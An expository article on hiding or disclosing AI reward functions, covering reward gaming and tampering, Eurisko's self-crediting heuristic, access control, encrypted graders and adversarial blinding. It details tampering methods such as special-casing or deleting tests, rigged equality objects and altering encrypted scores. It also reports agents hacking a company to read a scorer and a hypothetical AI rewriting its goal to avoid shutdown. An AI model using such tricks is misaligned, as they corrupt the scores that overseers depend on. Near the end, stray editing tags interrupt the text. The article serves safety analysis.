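# Hiding or Showing an AI's Reward Function: Inspection and Tamper-Resistance

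## Reward functions, tampering and the lesson of Eurisko

Developers build or train many AI systems to maximise a score. The rule or program that assigns the score is called the reward function, and somebody has to decide whether the system, the people who check it, both, or neither may read it. A system that can read its reward function may find ways to exploit or alter it, but people who cannot read it have no direct way to check what the system is trained or programmed to maximise. The problem is older than today's language models. A much-cited early case is Eurisko, a program from around 1980, and the repair its author made to it is still used as an example in arguments about how to protect an AI's objective.

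### A coding agent and its tests

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, describes how they interact. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and the environment is in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. In a task that ends at some final step T, the agent's goal in the simplest case is to maximize the expected sum Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T.

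One example is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Its task is to write a function that tells whether a given year is a leap year. (Leap years are divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400.) A test file next to the code calls the function with the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 and compares the results with the right answers, which are no, yes, no and yes. The agent's actions are its edits and commands. The reward stays at zero until the agent stops, and then equals the share of tests that pass. A correct function earns 1, and one that always returns "no" earns 0.5.

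The test file and the program that runs it make up the grader, the concrete mechanism that computes the reward for a task. In other tasks the grader might be a written rubric or a second model. The reward process is everything that produces the score, including the grader, the files it reads, any people who give feedback, and the place where the computer stores the result. "Objective" is the general word for what developers set a system to maximise. Older theoretical work often uses the term "utility function" instead, meaning a function over outcomes or whole histories that an agent maximises when choosing its actions.

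The textbook's convention places the grader outside the agent. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of the environment, regardless of what the agent knows about it. An agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still face a hard task, much as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. The reward computation has to stay outside the agent's control because it defines the task. In the leap-year example, this convention depends on file permissions, because the test file is on the same disk as the code and an agent with an ordinary editing tool can change it.

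### Gaming and tampering

The agent has at least two ways to score 1 without writing a correct function, both of which are called "reward hacking". It can write a function that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year. This function passes all four tests but is wrong about 2028. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. It is an example of reward gaming, which means getting a high score from an unchanged reward function in a way its designers did not intend. The agent can also open the test file and replace the four comparisons with lines that always pass. This is reward tampering, which means changing the reward process itself to get a higher score.

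*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction. Its example of gaming comes from Atari games. The experimenters first trained a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's feedback how to score behaviour. They then froze it and trained a new agent against it. As training went on, the score from the frozen model rose while the agent's real game score plummeted, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

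They list the parts of the reward process that an agent might tamper with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward. The coding agent has a counterpart for each. It could alter a human reviewer's ratings, give the grader a forged log, edit the test file, or write a 1 straight into the results. Their real example is the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. In 2018 they found such examples "somewhat contrived", but a coding agent that works in the same folder as its tests could tamper with its reward simply by editing them.

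Gaming and tampering need different fixes. A better grader can deal with gaming, at least in principle. If 2028 is added to the tests, for example, the special-cased function fails. Extra tests don't help against an agent that can delete them, so for tampering Leike and colleagues rely instead on the integrity of the software and hardware.

Older texts often use the term wireheading for an agent that stimulates its own reward directly instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word to experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. They ran a wire into a reward area of the rat's brain and gave the animal a lever that delivered a small shock there. The rats pressed the lever without rest, ignored food and water, and would cross an electrified grid to reach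 it. Yampolskiy compares this to counterfeiting in humans, because money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter makes money without producing either.

### Agents that edit their own code, and models with outside graders

Much of the older literature is about agents that can read and edit their own source code. This was a natural focus when AI programs consisted of rules and instructions that people had typed in. The goal was part of the code, so a program that could rewrite itself could in principle rewrite its goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Yampolskiy describes how self-editing could go wrong. A system that receives one point for each desirable action could edit its reward function to award 10, 100 or a million points for the same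 action, until it spent all its time adjusting the numbers and did no useful work.

A language model is built differently. It consists of a very large set of numerical weights, with no line where a programmer has written down the goal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a separate grader scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a test suite or a reward model of the kind Leike and colleagues describe, which is a second network trained on a user's feedback. The reward function is therefore part of the training system, and the finished model can run without it. For a language model, "rewriting its own reward function" means tampering with the grader during training or an evaluation.

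The finished model contains a learned objective, the goal it actually pursues, which may differ from the reward function that shaped it. Leike and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. But they also describe a "reward-result gap", a difference between the reward model and the reward function that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Sparse rewards or too little exploration can cause this gap even when the reward function is correct.

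Self-editing agents have returned in a practical form. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of proof and relies on tests. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects a parent, which reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes that feature into its own code. The system then scores the resulting agent on a coding benchmark. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The edits changed the tools and working procedures around the language model. The model's weights stayed frozen, and by design the agents could not modify the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. Lenat adopted a similar restriction for Eurisko after starting without one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related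 systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The worry about agents with access to their own code is therefore no longer only theoretical.

### The rule that credited itself

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide further discovery. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored every concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot, Worth, held a rating between 0 and 1000 that changed with experience. In a war game about space fleets, the concept of an energy gun started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to it. Another slot recorded who had created the concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer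 with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account, every such slot contained "Lenat" when the fleet experiments began, but more and more of them later contained the names of heuristics.

Heuristics were records too and had their own Worths. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run heuristics with higher Worths. A heuristic's Worth was thus roughly like an agent's reward, because it influenced which heuristics got used.

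Lenat deliberately let Eurisko modify itself. He drew no line between rules about a subject and rules about other rules, and he stored the control procedure in the same knowledge base as everything else, where the system could change it. He originally hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but he reports that this always ended in bugs. The first benefit he lists of having an explicit control procedure is that a user could ask Eurisko at any moment what it was doing, what a running function was for and why the program had called it, and get a more coherent explanation.

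Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. In the fleet game, each player spends a trillion credits under more than a hundred pages of rules, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew. This resembles reward gaming, because Eurisko left the rules unchanged and exploited a consequence that the rule writers had missed. Lenat did not mind, because he wanted to win the tournament.

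Lenat was bothered by H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced by itself. Its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what made it so good. Careful monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

H59 tampered with the grader's inputs by falsifying a record used in the rating, without changing the rating method. This required no foresight, because Eurisko generated rules and favoured those with good records, so a rule that gave itself a good record rose to the top. Yudkowsky (2001) quotes Lenat's passage in full in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to design benevolent AI, and says that Eurisko's particular failures reflected a search with very little intelligence.

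This kind of trick was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, which would have included any check for false credit. Lenat finally set apart a small body of code, which he called a "meta-level", that no rule could modify.

His account describes protecting the code from change but doesn't mention hiding it, so the rules may still have been able to read every line. The episode is therefore decent evidence for locking an objective but no evidence for concealing one, even though Yampolskiy classes Lenat's fix as an "inaccessible reward function", a category that also includes hidden and encrypted ones. If anything, openness helped Lenat, who could see a suspicious rating, read the rule behind it and watch that rule run. During the fleet experiments, he reviewed the program's output after about every twelve hours of machine time and threw out heuristics he judged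 invalid.

The H59 anecdote is limited evidence because it concerns a single program, and for decades outsiders had little beyond Lenat's own description of it. The Alignment Forum's entry on Eurisko records that the status of the source code was unknown until after Lenat's death in August 2023, when it was found in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. Yampolskiy also credits Lenat with a second story, in which Eurisko came to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries and then did nothing for the rest of the night. In 1983 Lenat singled out two strange bugs together, H59 and a heuristic that condemned all machine-made heuristics and, luckily, eliminated itself among the first. He did not include the idle night there, so it is safer to base the argument on H59.

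Yudkowsky accepted that sealing off the goal system had worked for Eurisko and thought it would probably work in the early stages of any AI. He did not think it would work in the long term, and wanted the AI itself to recognise that a change to its goals was likely to do harm.

Lenat's lock settled who could change the code, but not whether to show the objective or hide it. People can check an objective in open code, but the agent can also attack it. Hiding the objective may prevent both. In the leap-year example, if the test file is open, a reviewer can read it and notice that four years are too few to catch a function that special-cases them. The agent can read the same four years and write exactly that function, or rewrite the file if nothing prevents it. If the file is hidden, the agent can't copy the years and may be unable to attack the file, but a reviewer who can't see it either can't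 notice that the tests are inadequate.

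## Who can read the objective and who can change it

An objective can be transparent to a reviewer and hidden from the agent. For example, a developer can put the leap-year test file on a grading server, give the reviewer an account there, and send the agent only its score. The words "transparent" and "hidden" are too vague on their own, because they don't specify who has access, what that access allows, or which part of the system it covers.

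### Readers, kinds of access and layers

At least four parties may want access to the objective: the agent, its developer, an outside auditor, and the public. Their rights often differ. For example, a company's engineers might read a test suite every day while an auditor gets a summary and the public gets nothing. Since "overseer" can mean the developer, the auditor, or the public, one overseer may have access to an objective that another doesn't.

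Reading and changing are also separate rights. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on basic principles of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder treat unauthorised reading and unauthorised modification as different kinds of violation. They point out that an intruder can change information without seeing it. The coding agent could overwrite the whole test file, or write a 1 into the results, without reading either.

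Someone without read access may still infer a good deal. Saltzer and Schroeder mention intruders who see only how others use information and work out some of its content from the pattern. They also raise the possibility that people who can see only statistics about a file could discover individual entries. A test score is such a statistic. If the agent submits a function that always returns "no" and scores 0.5, it can conclude that half the tests expect "yes". If it then changes the answer for 2024 alone and the score rises to 0.75, it knows that 2024 is one of the test years.

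Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give these kinds of access a formal version. They draw the agent's situation as a graph in which solid arrows mean that one thing influences another, and dotted arrows mean that the agent knows something when it chooses an action. The reward at step t is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ), where Sₜ is the state of the environment and Θ stands for the parameters that fix what the reward function rewards. Each kind of access corresponds to an arrow:

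- Read access is a dotted arrow from Θ to the agent's action.
- Inference uses dotted arrows from past states, actions and rewards to the next action. Everitt and colleagues add these when Θ is unknown, because the agent's history then carries information about it.
- Write access is a solid arrow from the action Aₜ to the next version of the parameters, Θₜ₊₁.

In such a graph, the agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. Hiding the reward function removes a dotted arrow but leaves the path through Θₜ₊₁ in place, so tampering may still increase reward. Removing the solid arrow closes that path, however much the agent knows. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, so the graph can be used to rule out a motive but not to prove that one exists.

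The objective has several layers. In the leap-year task, the written specification is the sentence that asks for the function. The grader code is a separate layer, and it can disagree with the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the two disagree in order to study cheating. In one task, the agent must count certain integers in a range, and the altered test requires 3 when the correct count is 2. A reviewer who read only the specification would not know that the grader rewards a wrong answer.

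Other tasks use a reward model, whose weights are another layer of the objective. A reviewer who opens the weights file will find only numbers, and will usually learn more by running the model on examples. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to craft inputs that trick a reward model into scoring them too highly, and access to the weights would presumably make such inputs easier to find. Publishing the weights could therefore help an attacker more than a reviewer.

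People have to infer the learned objective, mostly from behaviour, because it isn't written in any file. A developer who publishes all of the grader's code therefore discloses only what training rewarded.

### Four arrangements for one test file

The table below covers only reading, and only one layer, the grader code. It compares one agent with one overseer at a time.

| | Agent can read the tests | Agent cannot read the tests |
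|---|---|---|
| Overseer can read the tests | The test file is in the project folder, which both the agent and the reviewer can open | The test file is on a grading server where the reviewer has an account, and the agent receives only a score |
| Overseer cannot read the tests | The test file is in a company's private folder, where the agent works but an outside auditor has no account | The test file is on a grading server in encrypted form, and neither the agent nor the auditor has the key |

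When the reviewer and the agent can both read the test file, the reviewer can improve the tests and the agent can special-case them. Special-casing is also easier to catch, because a reviewer who compares the agent's code with the tests will see the same years in both.

When only the overseer can read the objective, the agent is like an exam candidate who hasn't seen the questions. The reviewer can still judge and improve the tests, and the agent has no list of years to copy. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a more ambitious version called the "oblivious agent". Its designers choose a hidden utility function, u′, which the agent can call to score a state it is considering but can't examine or modify. Each score reveals something about the function, so the agent forgets a state's score once it has chosen its action. It also maximises u′ − k, where k measures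 how much it knows about the hidden function, so it loses points if it works out its purpose. The design is theoretical, and Garcia thought it was probably too early to test. The agent would need a good model of what its designers want, and he did not think any existing agent had one.

The opposite arrangement, in which only the agent can read the tests, is the worst for oversight. The agent can special-case the four years in the tests, while the auditor sees a perfect score and can't tell that handling those four years was enough to earn it. This can happen without anyone intending to hide the tests, for example when a language model generates thousands of them and no person reads them, even though the developer has access.

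If neither the agent nor the auditor can read the test file, even an honest mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent treats century years as leap years when they are divisible by 1000 instead of 400. Its function gives the right answers for the tested years, 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, so it scores 1, but it is wrong about 1600 and 2400. An auditor who could read the tests would see that they can't catch this error, but one who sees only the score has no reason to look for it.

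The same file can be readable to some parties and hidden from others. An engineer and the agent can both read a grader kept in the company's private folder, but the auditor can't. The company could truthfully call that grader transparent if it meant transparent to its own staff, and the auditor could truthfully call it hidden.

### Confidentiality and integrity

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a reason to borrow ideas from computer security here. It describes a learning system as having, in some sense, an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", because the system would exploit any fault in the reward that led to a higher score. This doesn't require malice, since Eurisko's self-crediting rule had no intentions and still did what an attacker would have done.

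Security engineers' standard terms for the two protections are confidentiality and integrity. The US government's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) takes its definitions from US law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A published statute has integrity without confidentiality, since anyone can read it but only the legislature can amend it. Write protection likewise leaves a test file readable but prevents changes to it.

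Yampolskiy places Lenat's fix in a category of "inaccessible" reward functions, which does not distinguish confidentiality from integrity. Hiding or encrypting a function mainly protects its confidentiality, while hardwiring it protects its integrity, as Lenat's protected code does.

The legal definition of integrity rules out only "improper" changes, so some people may still change the objective. Nobody could correct the loopholes that agents found in the frozen reward models that Leike and colleagues describe. A reviewer needs to be able to add 2028 to the tests. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as tampering, even if the agent leaves the existing function alone.

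Write protection takes more than marking a file read-only. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file means checking his current permissions, then whether he can change those permissions, then whether he can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. A coding agent with administrator rights can lift the restriction on a read-only test file. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default, so that mistakes in a protection system tend to deny access. A similar rule makes sense for graders. If a grader gives the full reward of 1 whenever the tests fail to run, an agent can earn it by making them crash.

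An untouched test file can give a corrupt score too. Zhong and colleagues describe a trick in which the agent's function returns an object instead of a plain answer. The agent defines equality for this object so that every comparison with it is true. The test file's comparisons are then worthless, because they run code that the agent supplied. To prevent this, the developer could run the agent's function separately and pass only plain "yes" or "no" answers to the grader. Protection against tampering has to cover the whole reward process, including the grader's inputs.

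An AI may have a reason to change its objective if other people can read it and react to it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers a hypothetical general AI that can rewrite its own utility function, which others can at least partly observe. In the paper's opening story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips learns that its programmers may switch it off. It rewrites its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, because it expects a sincere change to reassure them and so lead to more paperclips. Everitt and colleagues' proofs that certain agents have no reason to alter the reward function don't rule this out, because they assume that the function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, and an audience that responds to it would break that assumption.

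This argument could count against disclosure, but only for an agent with write access. It is also theoretical and concerns systems far more independent than a coding agent with a test file. If the developer has locked the objective, letting more people read it doesn't help the agent change it, at least by this route.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". Saltzer and Schroeder apply the idea to computers and call it "open design". They argue that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on "the ignorance of potential attackers". Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and a sceptical user can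 check it before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that keeping a widely distributed system secret isn't realistic.

The principle applies well to write protection. Here the key is the password or account that allows someone to edit the test file. A developer can publish the tests and the design of the permission system, and an agent without the password should still be unable to edit the tests. If publication reveals a way around the permissions, the system was already flawed, and the developer can fix it. Hiding the tests would be a poor substitute for write protection because an agent can delete or replace a file it has never read.

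An agent that knows the four years can game the tests without the password, by special-casing those years to get a score of 1. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests stopped agents from editing but not from special-casing. Locking a grader doesn't fix its flaws, and anyone who can read the grader can exploit them.

A cipher can remain secure after its method is published because the method doesn't reveal the key. A grader can remain reliable after publication only if knowing how it works doesn't make it easier to get a high score without doing the task. This is possible in simple cases, such as when the leap-year function will only ever receive years from 1 to 9999 and the grader checks every one of them against the right answer. Reading this grader gives the agent no unfair advantage, because any function that passes is correct for every year it will receive. The comparison itself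 must still be secure against tricks like the rigged object. Few tasks can be checked this completely. Nobody can list every input to a large program, and no complete test exists for whether an essay is good.

Developers can sometimes publish the grading method and keep secret only something small and easy to replace, like a good cryptographic key. They could publish the rule "check twenty years, drawn at random after the agent submits its code" and keep the draw secret until then. A reviewer can judge whether the method is sound, and the agent can't write code for particular years. If someone leaks the draw, the developer draws again. The four fixed years are a much worse secret because, once they leak, the grader remains exploitable until somebody writes new tests.

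A developer who hides a flawed grader is relying on what security engineers dismissively call "security through obscurity". They usually advise fixing the weakness and publishing the design. Their criticism is only partly fair here, because a developer may be unable to write a grader without weaknesses. In that case, secrecy can reduce gaming for a while, but it doesn't make the grader measure the right thing or prevent an agent from overwriting the result.

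### When the trade-off is real

A developer faces few tradeoffs if they can show the grader to overseers, keep the agent from reading it, and lock it against changes. In some real situations, doing all three is difficult or impossible.

It is hard to show tests to a reviewer while hiding them from an agent if both use the same channel. For example, if the reviewer can inspect the tests only in the project folder where the agent works, the agent can read them too. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to share as few mechanisms between users as possible, because each shared one is "a potential information path between users". This is often easy to fix, for instance by adding a second folder with its own permissions. It is harder when the overseer relies on AI to read the tests. Leike and colleagues propose training agents to help people evaluate other agents, and note that all of these agents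 might share parameters or even be copies of one another. If the assistant that reads the tests shares weights with the agent being tested, and training updates those weights on the assistant's work, information about the tests can reach the agent even if it has no access to the folder.

Publication can have a similar effect over a longer period. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, so a later agent may have learned a published grader during training. Blocking the agent's access to the file during a task then comes too late. The conflict is greatest for fixed tests, because a model can use any answers it remembers. A published rule that draws new random cases each time leaves much less to remember.

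The trade-off also arises when keeping the agent out requires keeping outsiders out too. A company may refuse to release its tests to anyone because it can't control where they go next. Its own engineers can still find the missing century years, but an auditor, a regulator or a member of the public has to take their word for it. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that contracts can partly substitute for technical protection, and a company could let an auditor read the grader under a confidentiality agreement, though this has some drawbacks. It can't make such an agreement with the whole public. Hiding the objective from agents may therefore make it much harder for the public to check, with little effect on a regulator's ability to do so.

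Encryption produces a conflict when it makes the function unreadable to everyone, but a developer can normally avoid this by giving the key to an auditor and keeping it from the agent. The auditor is then in the same position as a reviewer with an account on the grading server. If the developer destroys the key, or locks the function inside a device that no person can open, the overseers can't read the function either. They can still submit functions and look at the scores, but they have to infer the objective from those, just as the agent would.

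## The argument for hiding the reward function

To raise its score by deliberately changing its reward process, an agent has to know that the process exists, roughly where it is, and which change would help. If developers withhold that knowledge, the agent can't plan the change. This is the basic argument for hiding a reward function, and it rests on three premises:

1. An agent that cannot find or understand its reward process cannot plan to alter it.
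2. Developers can keep the process hidden for as long as they use the agent.
3. Hiding it takes little away from what the agent can do or from what overseers can check.

### Two versions of the proposal

Yampolskiy begins his list of possible remedies for wireheading with an "inaccessible reward function (e.g. hidden, encrypted and hardwired)". He expects this to work for early AI systems and for any system less intelligent than a human, but to backfire in superintelligent ones. He cites Eurisko and biology as precedents. He writes that people and higher animals can't normally access their own DNA or neurons, and that some "ultra-conserved" regions of the human genome suggest that even evolution tends not to change critical parts of the design.

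Neither precedent has much to do with secrecy. Lenat's remedy protected against changes. The conserved regions of the genome also resist change, but geneticists can read them like any other DNA.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests "adversarial blinding" as one of ten preliminary ideas in its discussion of reward hacking. Researchers could already train a neural network to carry little or no information about a chosen variable. Adversarial blinding would apply the same techniques to an agent so that it carries little or no information about how its reward works. The paper compares this to cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest, so that the model can't adapt to the test cases.

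Putting a test file on another server changes what the agent can reach, while blinding would change the agent itself. If blinding worked perfectly, the agent could read the test file and still not understand that the file determines its score.

### What ignorance prevents

Under Everitt and colleagues' causal definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it is able to do so and the event would increase its observed reward. Hiding the reward process can only affect the first condition, by making the agent less able to bring about the event. It doesn't affect the second, because a forged score of 1 would increase the agent's observed reward whether or not the agent knows how to forge it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise lists two requirements for tampering: enough intelligence to plan the actions and foresee their consequences, and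 the practical means to carry them out. Write protection removes the means, while concealment withholds information the agent needs for the plan.

A developer would have to hide a lot. In reinforcement learning theory, the agent can't reach the reward mechanism, but the same paper points out that the computer storing a general-purpose agent's rewards is part of the world the agent acts in. Leike and colleagues list four possible targets, and hiding the leap-year test file conceals only part of one of them, the code. A coding agent that knows how programmers usually run tests can guess that a results file exists, and may find it without seeing a test.

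Agents can also tamper without a plan. Everitt and colleagues describe this possibility with a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "competence often precedes comprehension". The rats with wires in their brains knew nothing about reward circuits, but they learned to press the lever, and Eurisko's H59 needed no foresight to credit itself. Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect. Suppose the coding agent usually scores 0.75, and once in a thousand attempts it runs a clean-up command that happens to delete the one failing test. The grader then finds only passing tests and returns 1. Because this attempt scored better than usual, the training algorithm makes the command more likely, and over many rounds running it can become a habit.

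Accidental tampering becomes rare when it takes several steps. If an exploit needs five particular actions in a row, and an uninformed agent takes each with a probability of 1 in 100, it will complete the sequence about once in ten billion tries. An agent that knows the steps can do it on the first try. Ignorance therefore protects against elaborate tampering but does little to prevent tampering that takes a single command. The premise is true as worded because it covers only planned tampering, but developers also need to prevent unplanned tampering.

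### Keeping the secret

Most objections to concealment are about how long it can last. Yampolskiy predicts that a superintelligent system would probably break any security mechanism or get access through a third party. He also predicts that if the system realised its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them "by any means necessary". He offers no argument that every security mechanism would fail, but the second prediction does identify a way the secret could get out, through the people who know it. An openly readable grader gives an agent no reason to pressure anyone for its contents, although the agent might still pressure people to change it.

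Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky for these objections, so the two don't count as independent support. Yudkowsky's doubts about sealing off the goal system concerned write protection of Lenat's kind. In the same work, he also rules out any design that relies on an AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, and this broader rule applies to secrecy too. The engineering argument for the rule is that a safeguard that depends on a system's weakness gets worse as the system improves. His further claim, that such safeguards "will fail utterly in the long term", is a forecast that depends on how far AI systems improve and whether their safeguards improve too.

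Instead of a lock, Yudkowsky proposed a ban that the AI would follow because it expected harm from breaking it. The AI would treat any action that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly problematic, and would not take such an action while it was unable to predict the consequences. The ban would loosen only as its predictions improved. The proposal doesn't require secrecy, but the AI must already have roughly the right goals.

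In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro asks whether people could stop a system from improving itself by both locking up its hardware and not telling it how to access its machine code. He answers that for an intelligent system such impediments "just become problems to solve". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk on the paper, he makes the same point about a built-in revulsion to self-modification. He says the system might get around it by building other agents to run the modified computations, or by adding a new layer of software on top of its own program and modifying that.

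This argument applies only if changing itself would serve the system's goals. In that case, a system that plans will look for a way past any barrier to the change. The argument explains why the system would try, but that it would succeed is again a prediction. The condition matters because Omohundro is discussing self-improvement, such as faster algorithms, and he expects most systems to protect their utility functions from change. He separately warns that a chess robot would be open to wireheading if its goal were to maximize a stored count of its wins, because it could increase the count without playing. His remark is therefore an argument against hiding a reward function mainly when the agent's goal is the score itself.

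Yampolskiy expected concealment to hold for early systems, but a recent incident counts against that. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The investigators also considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. So agents that were far from superintelligent apparently hacked a company to learn how a grader worked. This is one incident, and the motive is the investigators' reading of the evidence, but the incident fits Omohundro's account of barriers well.

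A model may also have read about its grader before it starts the task, in which case leaving the description out of the prompt doesn't hide it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) exposed four language models to synthetic documents about the environment that would run and test their code. It then trained them on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, using a prompt that didn't mention reward hacking. All four learned to hack the reward.

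### Encrypted and obfuscated graders

Yampolskiy mentions encryption only in passing. Ordinary encryption would protect a stored reward function, but a computer normally has to decrypt the function before running it, and an agent that controls the computer could read it then. Homomorphic encryption avoids this step by allowing computation on data that stays encrypted.

A toy version of the RSA cipher shows the idea. Anyone can encrypt a small number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. The holder of the secret key, 7, decrypts a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder. Someone without the key can multiply the encrypted numbers, 8 and 31, and take the remainder, which is 17. The key holder decrypts 17 to 8, which is 2 × 4, so the other person has multiplied the two original numbers without seeing either. Anyone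 could work out the key with numbers this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. This cipher allows only multiplication, but fully homomorphic schemes, the first of which dates from 2009, also allow addition. Together, these operations can build any fixed computation, though it runs far more slowly than on unencrypted data.

In the leap-year task, the developer could encrypt the four years and their expected answers and put them on the agent's machine. The machine would compare the agent's answers with the encrypted ones and produce an encrypted score. This would hide the tests, the intermediate results and the score, but the grader's existence would still be visible, and the general form of the calculation might be too.

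The agent can't hold the key, because the key would decrypt the tests as well as the score. The developer or an auditor has to hold it, decrypt each score and pass the result to the training algorithm. But a developer with a secure machine for this could usually run the whole grader there, unencrypted, with much less computation. Homomorphic encryption is worth the extra computation only when the grading has to run on a computer controlled by the agent or by someone else the developer doesn't trust.

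Encryption doesn't stop tampering either, and homomorphic encryption makes one form of tampering easier. Suppose the encrypted score in the toy cipher is 17, which stands for 8. The agent can multiply it by 8, the encrypted form of 2, and take the remainder, which is 4. The key holder will decrypt this to 16, so the agent has doubled a score it couldn't read. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate proof that the machine ran the right computation on the right inputs.

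Even with perfect encryption, the decrypted score leaks information about the tests, because it must depend on how well the agent's answers match the hidden ones to be useful for training. Four equally weighted tests give five possible scores, so each score can reveal up to log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits, and an agent may receive many scores. A language model may never see the score, but training uses it to adjust the model's weights, which can then encode some of the information.

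With program obfuscation, the developer instead rewrites the grader so that anyone can run it and read the score, but nobody can easily understand how it works. There is no key holder to limit how often the agent asks for a score, so an agent with a copy could try millions of candidate answers in private. Cryptographers have also proved that no method can hide everything about every program except its inputs and outputs. For a grader, obfuscation is the weaker protection of the two. It also makes oversight harder, because an auditor who receives only the obfuscated version can't read it either.

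### Training an agent not to know

text if a title requires one, and this title doesn't.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) describes the usual design of adversarial blinding as a game between three components. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. A classifier uses the representation to do the main task, and an adversary uses it to guess the variable that the designers want to remove. This method doesn't depend on keeping a file away from the agent.

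Let L_task be the classifier's error and L_adv the adversary's error. Training adjusts the adversary to make L_adv small. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder and classifier to make

L_task − λ L_adv

small, where λ sets how much the blinding counts against the main task. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail. In practice, programmers often use a "gradient reversal layer". This passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back, so whatever would have helped the adversary makes the encoder less useful to it. The ideal result is zero mutual information between the representation and the variable, which means that seeing the representation doesn't improve anyone's guess.

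The method does remove information. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) reported encouraging results in removing text from images, although it noted that the contest between the network and its adversary made training unstable. But a network can defeat the adversary it trained against while a different adversary can still recover the hidden information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to judge the sentiment of texts while hiding the race of the writer. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about as good as guessing. They then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, and it was right 56.0% of the time. This is why *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations* recommends freezing the encoder at the end and continuing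 to train the adversary. If the adversary still can't recover the variable, that is some evidence that the information is gone.

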